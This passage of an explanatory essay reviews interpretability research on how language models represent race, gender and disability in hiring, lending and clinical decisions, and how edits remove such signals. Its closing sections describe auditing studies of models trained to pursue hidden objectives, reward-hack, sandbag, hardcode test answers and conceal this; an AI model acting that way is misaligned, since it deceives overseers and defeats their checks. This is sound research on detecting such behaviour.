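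Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the activations at the last position in the prompt, where the model makes its decision. At each layer, they subtracted the activations for the White name from those for the matching Black name and averaged the results over all pairs. The length of this average difference, μ, rose from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the next-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. When they paired names from the same racial group instead, the differences were much smaller. This is good evidence that the model represents something about race beyond the differences between any two names.

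They also conclude that the model amplifies the racial signal as it works and then suppresses it at the end, but the evidence for this is weaker. The difference was about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so much of its growth between those layers may simply reflect activations growing overall. Models of this kind also rescale their activations just before the output, which could explain part of the final drop. And the paired activations pointed in slightly less similar directions in the last layer than before it, which we would not expect if the model were erasing the difference there.

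### Steering as a test

To find out whether the difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added it back to the activations of individual applications:

h′ = h + d·α·μ

Here h is the model's activation at some layer and h′ is the altered version. The direction d is +1 to push the application toward the Black average and −1 to push it toward the White average. The strength α is the number of copies of the average difference to add. The strengths tested ranged from 5 to 40.

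Researchers took 100 pairs of applications, in which the model had approved 32 of the applicants with White names. For these 32, they shifted the model's activations toward the average for Black names by adding multiples of the difference between the two groups' averages. Adding 40 times the difference in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all the approvals into denials. The same kind of shift had little effect in later layers. But when the researchers took the difference from layer 46 and added it at layer 24, a multiple of 10 reversed every approval. They infer that the layer 46 difference still carries information relevant to the decision. However, it is a much longer vector, so adding 10 times that difference may change the activations more than adding 40 times layer 24's own.

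The effect was asymmetric. Steering denied applicants with Black names toward the White average rarely got them approved, and steering denied applicants with White names toward the Black average didn't help them either. The asymmetry was reversed in another open model, Qwen2.5-14B, where steering worked best on applicants with Black names and in later layers. A third model, Llama-3.1-8B, stopped giving coherent answers when the researchers steered it strongly enough to have an effect. Before steering, all three models treated the two groups about equally.

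So in two of the models, a racial difference in the activations can influence the decision. It is hard to tell whether it normally does, because the push was so large. Since μ is about 1% of the size of an activation, 40 copies come to about 40%, which is further than any applicant's name would move the model. Changing the name produces one copy on average, and the matched applications had already shown that this change favors neither group.

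In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered one model to translate from English to Spanish and another to put verbs into the past tense. Steering worked, but the effective vectors were 26 and 77 times as large as the change that occurred when the models did these tasks unsteered. Edits the size of the natural change did very little. A large steering vector can therefore produce the right answer without recreating the state the model normally uses to reach it.

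Shih and colleagues also show what better evidence would look like. They trained models to track a state through a series of moves, then changed the internal value of the state without changing the text. If a model was computing from that value, it should apply the next move to the altered state. The models did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of similar complexity. This test requires knowing the correct rule for updating the state, and nobody has such a rule for what a mortgage model would do with an applicant's race.

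Small edits can also mislead. Shih and colleagues copied activations from a prompt on which the model performed the task into one on which it didn't. Copying them at a single layer gave less than 2% of the improvement from copying them at that layer and every remaining one. The model obviously used the information in the first prompt, but a natural-sized edit at one layer hardly revealed it. So if a natural-sized racial edit at one layer of Gemma changed no decisions, that wouldn't prove that the model ignores race.

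Researchers can check how far an intervention moves a model's activations from their normal values. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), interventions on Gemma 3 kept the activations close to the range found on ordinary inputs and still changed the model's stated confidence. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical work, recommends swapping in activations from other real inputs when the aim is to learn how a network reasons, because steering can create activations that no real input would produce.

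### An internal estimate of competence

A model might not treat race as a reason for anything and still let it color some other judgment, such as how capable a person seems. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for this in three small open models. They averaged the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", subtracted the average for sentences written by self-described beginners, and called the result the expertise vector, e. A person's expertise score is then

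E = h·e / |e|

which measures how far the activation h lies in the direction of e. The score behaved sensibly in most tests. It was higher for adults than for children, and higher for people who worked in the field they were asking about than for people who didn't.

Fuentes and Mueller then gave the models 111 résumés for an IT job, varying the names to suggest different races and genders. Adding the expertise vector to Gemma-2-2B's activations raised the share of candidates it would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting the vector cut the share to 24.8%. In Llama-3-8B, subtracting it cut the share from 95.3% to 41.2%. The vector can therefore influence hiring, but when Llama wasn't being steered, the candidates it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. Its ordinary decisions seem to have depended on something else, and Fuentes and Mueller suggest qualities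 such as adaptability and teamwork.

They say in their main text that race and gender affect the models' internal estimates of competence even where the outputs show no disparity. Their detailed results give this only limited support. In the hiring test, neither the hiring rates nor the expertise scores differed significantly by race or gender. Gemma-2-2B, for example, would have hired between 47% and 50% of each group, and the average scores were all between 34.9 and 35.1. When users described themselves while asking for professional advice, the scores varied more, but they again note no significant differences by race or gender.

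Income had a clearer effect. The models generally wrote more complex answers for people who reported high incomes than for those who reported low ones. This difference appeared in ordinary use, and an auditor could have found it by reading the answers. In Gemma-2-9B, people with low incomes were among those with high expertise scores, so the score doesn't seem to explain why they got simpler answers. It is also debatable whether a simpler answer is worse.

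### Whether race has a feature of its own

Steering with an average difference shows that a direction in the activations has an effect, but the direction could mix race with class, region or anything else that names suggest. To find out what it contained, Tripathy and Buckmann used sparse autoencoders to break the activations down into candidate features. At four layers of Gemma 3, they looked for the features that differed most between Black and White names after allowing for credit score, income and the other details on the form. None of the top features had a recognizable connection with race. They suggest that race may be spread over many features, or that their autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small to isolate it.

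Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, had more success with the same kind of tool. They ran hospital discharge summaries through two Gemma 2 models and searched for the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or White, although only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. The most predictive feature in each model responded to phrases such as "African American", to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and to mentions of incarceration, gunshot wounds and cocaine use.

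Ahsan and Wallace then turned this feature up and asked the models whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points. The models also explained their answers, but none of the explanations mentioned race, even though it was the only thing the researchers had changed. The researchers chose a steering strength that produced plenty of "yes" answers while keeping the text fluent, so the feature may have a much smaller effect on an ordinary note.

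These autoencoders also had about 16,000 features, so size alone probably doesn't explain why Tripathy and Buckmann found nothing. The two studies used different models and texts, and a discharge summary contains many more clues to a patient's race than the single name on a mortgage form. Ahsan and Wallace also recorded each feature's highest activation anywhere in the document, whereas the mortgage study concentrated on the last position in the prompt, where a feature that responds to a name may no longer be active. Feature labels can also be misleading. Public documentation described one feature as being about vehicle repairs, but in hospital notes it responded to heart-valve replacements.

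Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, take a position in between. They studied single neurons in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using one dataset of toxic statements about minorities and another of 17,281 sentences from clinical notes. Some clinical sentences state the patient's race, and others only hint at it, for instance by mentioning a Spanish interpreter. The researchers trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict the group from the activations, then searched the last four layers for neurons that pushed in the same direction as the probe. They named each neuron based on the words it made the model more likely to produce.

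When the text mentioned race explicitly, Hu and colleagues found neurons for words such as "African" and "black". When it only hinted at race, they found neurons for places, such as Haiti and the Caribbean for Black patients and Moscow for White patients. Moscow appeared because Russian was the most common language mentioned for White patients in the data. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B promoted "racist", "Harlem" and "segregation". Hu and colleagues conclude that the models spread race over many units, but that people can say what many of those units represent. Their method favors finding units that people can interpret, since they kept a neuron only if its words clearly matched the group. It can't show how much of the information lies in neurons that nobody could interpret.

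Hu and colleagues also asked the models to guess patients' races from the hints. Llama-3.1-8B guessed that 395 of 537 White patients were Asian. When they reversed the neurons linked to explicit labels for Asian people, the model stopped giving that answer in the cases it had got wrong, and about 80% of its new guesses were correct. Ruling out one answer helped, since the model had only three options. Reversing the neurons linked to hints had less effect, even though those neurons had been more active in Llama, so a neuron's activity is a poor guide to its influence. They did not test whether the same neurons affect diagnosis or treatment.

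The three studies disagree less than they first appear to. Even the best feature that Ahsan and Wallace found was only a moderate predictor of race. Given one Black and one White patient chosen at random, it would rank them correctly 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger, compared with 50% for guessing. A model could easily have a few features that people can label "race" and still keep much of the relevant information elsewhere, so an auditor who checked only the labeled features could clear a model too soon.

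### Attributes that change ordinary decisions

The clearest evidence that models use protected attributes comes from an experiment that mostly examined their choices rather than their activations. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) asked 29 models to choose between pairs of résumés for 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices. The résumés explicitly stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status, which the researchers varied independently of qualifications.

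Among the 20 instruction-tuned models, being female raised a candidate's estimated odds of being chosen over another candidate by 13% and being Black by 8%, while reporting a disability lowered them by 6%. All 20 models favored women, and 18 favored Black candidates. Human employers in a large review of field experiments behaved differently, giving equally qualified Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41% fewer.

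To see where the preferences came from, Wang and colleagues compared ten instruction-tuned models with the same models before alignment, the later stage of training that adapts them to human norms and preferences. They report that alignment increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and increased the disability penalty by 152%. But the earlier versions chose almost at random, and alignment made the models respond three to five times as strongly to every qualification. The table converts the same estimates into odds, then divides each one by the effect of an extra year of education.

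| Candidate | Change in odds before alignment | Change in odds after alignment | Worth in years of education, before | Worth in years of education, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +2.6% | +13.5% | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Black | +1.9% | +10.1% | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Disabled | −3.4% | −8.3% | −1.6 | −0.9 |

Relative to the effect of education, alignment barely changed the advantages for women and Black candidates, and it reduced the disability penalty by almost half. The results are similar relative to work experience. The changes in odds still matter to applicants, because a disabled candidate competing against an equally qualified rival does worse after alignment than before. But the figures are at least as consistent with alignment having made the models' decisions less erratic as with it having given them new preferences.

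Wang and colleagues also examined the activations of Olmo-3-32B, a model whose developers have published its training data. They changed one label on a résumé, for example from "no disability" to "disability", and measured how far this moved the activations toward choosing that candidate. Alignment made almost no difference to this movement in the early layers, but by the last layer it had changed the movement by +0.267 for gender, +0.440 for race and −0.083 for disability. Moving toward an answer at the last layer is nearly the same as giving it, so these figures partly repeat the hiring results. The new finding is that alignment's effects on the three attributes diverge in the deeper layers.

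The same study suggests a cause in the alignment data. Among 110,295 safety examples used to align Olmo, disability came up a little less often than race or gender, and examples advocating equality were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing one dataset with one family of models. Retraining a model on a more balanced set of examples would be a better test.

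Both this study and the mortgage study tested Llama-3.1-8B. It showed no racial gap on mortgages, but like all the other aligned models it favored women for jobs. Differences between the tests could explain this. The mortgage forms suggested race only through names, while the résumés stated each attribute. Choosing between two candidates also reveals slight preferences that a yes-or-no decision might hide. So a finding that a model doesn't use an attribute applies to a particular task and way of conveying the attribute, and may not hold when either changes.

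### Three readings of a hidden representation

A model can represent race but treat applicants of different races alike, as Gemma 3 did on mortgages. People who accept all the measurements may still disagree about what to call this.

One view is that the representation is wrong even while it has no effect. Fuentes and Mueller come close to this when they define bias to include any effect of race or gender on a model's internal estimate of competence, even if the output stays the same. Someone may hold this view because they find a demeaning association objectionable even if it never affects anyone, which is a value judgment that no measurement could confirm or refute. Or they may think the association will eventually affect a decision, which researchers can investigate.

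There is some evidence for the prediction. Tripathy and Buckmann found that people could manipulate Gemma into treating the two groups differently. Information can also bypass a model's carefully trained answers, because other software can read the model's encodings directly. According to *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), models that handle both images and text encoded florists, nurses and preschool teachers as female, but some or most of the models called them male when the picture was unclear and the models had to choose a gender.

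It is less clear that the difference in Gemma amounts to prejudice. The hospital feature that responded to both "African American" and "incarceration" looks like a stereotype, but the mortgage vector is only an average difference between names. Pushing the model's representations of White applicants toward it led to denials, which suggests a link between Black names and bad credit. Yet Qwen's decisions were most sensitive for applicants with Black names, and a shared racial stereotype would not obviously produce opposite patterns in two models. Very large pushes may also disturb a model in ways largely unrelated to what the vector represents.

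A second interpretation is that the representation is a harmless by-product of learning language. Some names are more common in some communities, and a model may need that information to interpret a novel or a news report. Hu and colleagues say that representing race is not inherently a problem, and that bias depends on how a model uses the representation. This interpretation is right only if no later part of the network uses the information when it shouldn't. The equal approval rates and the small size of the difference support that for one mortgage prompt, but the hiring results show that assuming the same for other tasks would be risky.

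On the third reading, the representation helps make a safeguard possible, because a model may have to recognize that race is at issue before it can avoid a racist answer. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". An unbiased model would pair "black" with the negative word half the time. The unaligned version did so 64.1% of the time, and the aligned version 91.4%. When the researchers asked outright whether black goes with revolvers, alignment instead reduced biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1%.

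The activations of a smaller Llama 3 model suggested why. In the word-pairing task, the aligned version represented "black" and "white" mainly as colors, while the unaligned version leaned slightly toward race. When Sun and colleagues replaced these activations with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white", the share of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training the model to read the words as racial terms lowered the share to 42.4%. They think recognizing race triggers the model's safeguards, though they did not observe the safeguards directly. The training examples also described racial disparities at work, so the training may have taught the model to be careful as well as to notice race.

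Sun and colleagues count an answer as biased if people could plausibly take it as racial, whatever lies behind it. The original answers may therefore not be racist, since a model that reads "black" as a color may be repeating an old association between darkness and danger. Their evidence also comes from ambiguous words, which are a different sort of clue from an applicant's name on a mortgage form. Nobody has shown that Gemma needs its representation of race to treat mortgage applicants alike.

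If the representation is a latent wrong, the developer has a reason to remove it, but if a safeguard depends on it, removing it could make the model's decisions less fair. Researchers could test for such a safeguard by deleting the racial difference from Gemma's activations and checking whether the two groups still got equal approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann only added to the difference, although Karvonen and Marks have tried deletions of this kind in hiring tests.

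## Deciding which internal features a model may use

A developer who finds a racial difference inside a hiring model can try to remove it, but first has to decide that the difference doesn't belong there and then choose what to put in its place. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edited four open language models this way and nearly eliminated the gaps in the models' hiring decisions. Several of the choices behind that result were the researchers' own judgments and could not be read from the models.

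### Realistic prompts and unequal interviews

In earlier, simpler hiring tests, a warning against discrimination was enough to make models treat groups alike. Karvonen and Marks tested whether such warnings still work when the prompts look more like an employer's. They took 111 real résumés for IT jobs, varied only the names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. In the simple version, the open models' interview rates differed between groups by about two percentage points at most. The researchers then added a company's name, its locations and a description of its culture (from Meta's careers page, for example), or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

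The gaps in interview rates grew to as much as 12 percentage points. Mistral Small 24B's preference for Black candidates rose from 2 points to 11. Commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also developed gaps. All the gaps favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the passages on diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about as large after they cut those passages.

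The direction of a model's bias may depend on the job ad. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that models favored non-White candidates when an ad used inclusive language, but marked them down when it stressed cultural fit. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models reading Japanese résumés preferred women, even when instructed to ignore names and gender.

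When Karvonen and Marks asked models to explain their decisions, none of the explanations they checked mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed. An employer who relied on these explanations would have seen nothing wrong. In one pair, the model judged that Tamika Williams's military IT skills would carry over to Meta, but counted the same background against Todd Baker.

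Karvonen and Marks had to decide that these gaps were a fault before they could start fixing them. One of their anti-bias instructions forbids favoring historically disadvantaged groups as well as disfavoring them, which is close to the US law on disparate treatment. Another is to look for job requirements that might needlessly exclude protected groups, which is closer to disparate impact. But they measured success by whether identical résumés had equal interview rates, which tests only for disparate treatment. A model could pass this test while applying a pointless requirement that screens out far more women than men.

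### Why move everyone to the midpoint?

To find a direction for race, the researchers ran each model on short, invented decision problems about Black and White people. As in the mortgage study, they subtracted one group's average activations, r₋, from the other's, r₊. They then scaled each coordinate by how much it usually varies and set the length of the result to 1. Call this direction u. The projection ⟨v,u⟩ measures how far an activation v lies along it, and the midpoint between the two groups is

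b = ½(⟨r₊,u⟩ + ⟨r₋,u⟩)

The edit, known as affine concept editing, moves every activation to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (⟨v,u⟩ − b)u

Suppose the average projection is 4 for group A and −2 for group B, so b is 1. The formula subtracts 4 units of u for an A applicant at 5 and adds 4 for a B applicant at −3. Every applicant ends up at 1, and whatever the model represents at right angles to u stays the same. Karvonen and Marks made this edit in every layer and at every position in the text, for race and gender together.

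The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge exam dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The directions came from invented problems but worked on real résumés, so the models had probably been using information encoded along them. This is better evidence than the mortgage steering study provides, because this edit moves applicants' activations only to a point between the two groups, while that study pushed activations much further than any name would.

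But moving everyone to 4, or to any other single number, would also close the gap. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) introduced the edit in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*. They point out that zero is not a meaningful default, since typical activations are often far from it. Their formula needs a reference point, and they used the average of one of their two groups. Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint and called it neutral. They had also tried removing the projection, which sets it to zero, but this left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. These are technical reasons to avoid some reference points, but they don't show that 1 is fairer than 4.

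Two hypothetical applicants are equally qualified, one at each group's average. The model's interview score is 50 plus the projection, and anyone who scores at least 52 gets an interview.

| Edit | Applicant from A | Applicant from B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54, interview | 48, no interview |
| Move everyone to 4 | 54, interview | 54, interview |
| Move everyone to 1 | 51, no interview | 51, no interview |
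| Move everyone to −2 | 48, no interview | 48, no interview |

Moving everyone to 4 treats every applicant, in this one respect, as a typical member of A. That would make sense to someone who thinks the model scores A's applicants correctly and B's too low. Someone who thinks B's scores are right and A's are too high would choose −2. The midpoint is right if the model is wrong about both groups by the same amount. To find out which of these is true, an employer would need evidence about how well people from each group do the job, which the activations don't contain.

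The midpoint also gives the groups equal weight, whatever their size. If 80% of applicants belonged to A, the average projection would be 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−2) = 2.8, and moving everyone to 1 would lower the scores of most applicants.

In the realistic tests, the edit raised the share of candidates Gemma-3 12B accepted for interviews from 53.5% to 67.0% and lowered Mistral's from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but the edit probably also made Gemma-3 12B more lenient. Even if its racial and gender gaps had both been 12 points, raising everyone to the rate for Black women would have added only about 12 points to the average, less than the actual rise of 13.5 points.

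### What a college signals

Employers sometimes remove names from résumés, but other details can reveal race. Karvonen and Marks tested this by adding membership in a college's alumni technology network to anonymous résumés. They used two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, and two mostly White colleges in the same cities, Georgetown and Emory, with broadly similar academic standing. The models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges. The edit reduced this preference too, although the researchers had not used colleges to build the edit.

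They acknowledge that a college may also signal prestige, region or academic focus, and that they can't definitively separate these from race. Their best evidence that the model responded to race is that editing the race direction reduced the preference. But like the mortgage vector, that direction may mix race with other things, so the edit could reduce the preference even if the model had been responding partly to prestige or region.

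An employer would probably want to treat these signals differently. A firm hiring for its Washington office might reasonably care that a candidate from Howard or Georgetown knows the city. Using prestige is more debatable, and using race would be illegal. An employer that applies the edit to remove race also loses whatever else lies along the direction, but if it leaves the direction alone, some of what it calls prestige may be race.

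### Asking people which features are relevant

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method, Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), in which a person makes this decision one feature at a time. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find the features that most influence a classifier. A person looks at the text that activates each feature and judges whether the feature is relevant to the task. The researchers then delete the irrelevant features and can retrain the classifier on the remaining ones.

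The researchers tested the method on a classifier that uses short biographies to predict whether someone is a professor or a nurse. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier got the profession right only 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. It relied on 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated words. Deleting all 55 raised accuracy on profession to 88.5% and cut the match with gender to 54.0%, close to chance. Retraining the classifier on the same one-sided data then raised accuracy to 93.1%, about the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data.

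The researchers could not have learned from the training data which features to delete. The data contained no male nurses or female professors, so gender predicted the labels perfectly, just as district would predict group in a completely segregated town. The researchers could tell the features apart because they knew what they wanted the classifier to do. Marks and colleagues say that signals like gender are a problem because they are unintended, not because they predict badly.

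The judgment was easy in this experiment because hardly anyone thinks a pronoun makes someone a nurse. It would be harder for a feature that responded to descriptions of looking after small children. Such a feature might give the classifier information about a pediatric nurse's work, but it might also activate more often on biographies of women.

*Salient ImageNet* (2021) had already put similar questions to a vote. Five crowd workers looked at each of 1,160 pairings of an image feature with a class of object. A feature counted as spurious for a class if most of them said it showed the background or a separate object, which happened in 160 pairings. Under that rule, the anglers' fingers that helped classifiers recognize fish would be spurious. The paper warns that the method might miss signals such as gender or race, which have no particular place in a picture.

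Since 2024, researchers have sped up or automated much of SHIFT. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared its ratings with their own on 60 examples and adjusted its instructions. Agreement then reached 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They say their tests still rely on subjective hypotheses about which concepts an autoencoder should learn.

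SHIFT has also become a standard benchmark. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses a version that fixes in advance which attribute is the target, such as profession, and which is unwanted, such as gender. Researchers can then compare how cleanly their autoencoders separate the two without considering whether they should be separated. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) cut the time needed to find the influential features in Gemma-2-9B from 908 seconds to 107. They still picked out the gender features by hand, and these figures don't include that time.

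The same approach can target features unrelated to protected attributes. *SteerRM* (2026) applies it to reward models, which score answers during a language model's training, and suppresses features that respond to formatting. Suppressing them makes sense if a neat layout raises the score of a poor answer, but someone who asked for a table would want the format to count.

### Removing a stereotype but keeping the knowledge

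Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tried to remove stereotypes from a model without removing its knowledge of demographic groups. They first classified demographic information as relevant when the model links a name to a race or gender, irrelevant when it links an occupation to one, and sometimes relevant when it links an occupation to a level of education. They then had Gemma-2-9B label lists of names and occupations, and deleted features that seemed to drive its answers.

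Deleting the features that most influenced the model's answers about race and names cut racial stereotyping of occupations by 34.2%, while accuracy on names fell by 2.1%. The equivalent deletion for gender cut stereotyping by 6.1%, and accuracy rose by 0.8%. So the model could lose some stereotypes and keep nearly all its accuracy. But the results for race were uneven: stereotyping fell for engineers and sheriffs but rose for janitors and carpenters. Another way of choosing the features increased racial bias by more than 95%.

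These percentages depend on what an unbiased answer would look like. Shan and Mueller measure bias by Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ P(c) · log[P(c)/R(c)]

where P(c) is the share of the model's answers in category c and R(c) is the share in a reference distribution. Suppose the model labels an occupation female nine times out of ten. With an even split as the reference, the bias is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If 90% of people in that occupation are women and the reference is the actual workforce, the bias is zero. Shan and Mueller use an even split for race and gender but US labor statistics for education. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop a model from repeating patterns of exclusion, but a model answering a factual question about the workforce should match the workforce.

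Education also needed a different method. When Shan and Mueller deleted the most influential features, bias rose by 75.5%, because the model started assigning a bachelor's degree to occupations regardless of what those jobs required. Deleting the features most correlated with the labels cut bias by about 31%. They conclude that a single edit for every kind of bias may not be possible.

Many of the influential features responded to formal phrasing, technical terms and academic language, not to race or gender. The researchers think the model used this kind of language as a proxy in stereotypes about competence. A developer might want to delete such features from a model that screens job applicants, but a model that drafts contracts or summarizes scientific papers needs them.

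### When different treatment is correct

Some tasks require a model to distinguish between groups. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions for *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, half of which call for treating groups differently. In one, a synagogue is looking for an executive director, and the correct answer is that it may restrict its search to Reform Jews. Most US employers may not choose staff by religion, so a model that advises on hiring has to consider religion for the synagogue but disregard it for most other employers.

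When Wang, Phan and colleagues told models to be unbiased, the models usually got worse at questions that call for a distinction. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences led them to draw distinctions where they shouldn't. The researchers doubt that any single prompt can specify when different treatment is appropriate.

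They separate questions of fact from questions of value. One question of value asks for which group there should be a greater effort to increase the number of management analysts, and they count "Black Americans" as the correct answer. They expect some users to prefer other values, and let them choose which parts of the test to use. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) takes a similar position and treats awareness of meaningful differences as a complement to formal equality.

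Medicine has a clear example of a proper use of sex. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle. The current US formula, which *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* sets out, includes sex because women have less muscle on average, so the same level of creatinine suggests weaker kidneys in a woman than in a man. For a creatinine level c above k, the estimate is

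142 × (c/k)^(−1.2) × 0.9938^age

with k equal to 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and a further factor of 1.012 for women. At age 50 and a creatinine level of 1.2 milligrams per deciliter, the result is about 55 for a woman and 74 for a man. An estimate that stays below 60 for three months is a standard sign of chronic kidney disease.

If a hospital treated sex as Karvonen and Marks did and gave both patients the midpoint, each would get about 64, and doctors could miss the woman's disease. A language model may not calculate the formula internally, so editing its activations might not produce this exact error. But the model would still need to use sex to read the test correctly, so a developer who had removed its gender direction for hiring would have good reason to put it back.

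Older versions of the formula also used race. They raised the estimates for Black patients by 21.2% or 15.9%, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*, because earlier studies had found higher creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured kidney function. Anyone could read the formula, but doctors disagreed about whether it should include race. In July 2020, two US kidney organizations set up a task force, which spent ten months on the question. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists the six things the task force considered, including accuracy, the diversity of the populations studied and the consequences for patients' care. The task force recommended a formula without race. Supporters of the change treat sex as a biological variable and race as a social and political one.

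*Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* explains that deleting the race term alone would have made the formula underestimate Black patients' kidney function more, so researchers recalculated the other coefficients. SHIFT's optional retraining serves a similar purpose. Williams (2023) criticizes the decision to remove race in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, arguing that the old formula led to the same treatment for Black and non-Black patients whose kidneys worked equally well, and that the new one would cancel a diagnosis of kidney disease for 5.51 million non-Black adults. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* reports that, in a European cohort, the new formula identified more kidney disease among people of African descent but was no more accurate overall.

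A language model reading a patient's notes has no single race term to delete. Ahsan and Wallace asked a model to invent patients who abused cocaine, and 88% of the patients it described were Black. Telling it to avoid stereotypes cut that share to 64%, and deleting the feature they had linked to Black patients cut it to 46%. But when models assessed real hospital notes, deleting several race features changed the strength of their yes-or-no answers by less than 3%. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex notes, race may be spread out and mixed with clinical concepts.

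Ahsan and Wallace want to stop models from relying on race where it is irrelevant, but not to make them ignore it completely, since that could mean ignoring relevant medical facts associated with race. For example, high blood pressure in pregnancy activated the feature for Black patients, but it also matters to a patient's care. If a model gives it weight, someone has to work out whether the model is using it to assess the pregnancy or as a stand-in for race. They say that an interpretability tool has not served its purpose if people must still make that judgment about each clinical concept.

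## Whether reading a model's goals would settle the question

Ahsan and Wallace didn't want people to have to judge a model's clinical concepts one by one. Reading the model's goal instead would be one way to avoid this. On this view, the district card was hard to judge only because people could see the variable but not the goal behind it. If researchers could read goals as easily as weights, they could distinguish a network whose goal is to exclude group A from one whose goal is to predict default, and treat each accordingly.

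Reading a model's goals would expose the exclusion lender if it had trained its wish to exclude into a network. It would reveal much less about the repayment lender, whose network would have no hidden goal. Researchers would learn that the network predicts default, but not why district helps it do so or whether a lender may use it.

If people don't know what a model's goal is, better methods of reading the model could reveal it. But they may know the goal exactly and still disagree about whether it is acceptable, and then better methods won't help.

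### Finding a hidden objective

Researchers use auditing games to test whether they can find a model's goals. One group plants an objective in a model, and another group looks for it without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues studied a model that had learned reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the scores are meant to measure. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

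That work introduced a simple trick in which auditors make a chatbot write the user's next message instead of a reply. The chatbot may have learned to hide something in its replies without learning to hide it when it writes as the user.

Auditors have done worse in other games. In one, some models were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities, and the auditors couldn't identify them just by talking to them. Some tools that read the models' activations looked promising afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that this is weak evidence that the tools would have worked during the game. The game also had only ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often such audits succeed.

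People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a test that uses an AI auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behavior with either sample conversations or invented documents describing it, then trained the models not to admit to it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

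The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It had a helper model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they made the auditor slightly worse on models with the stricter training against confessing.

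One reason is that an auditor can see a clue without forming the right hypothesis from it. In a model that cheated on coding tasks by writing in the expected test answers, a sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The auditor asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A better auditor might have followed the clue, and much stronger models than Haiku 4.5 are now available. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that behaviors planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge on their own.

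### Reading activations in plain English

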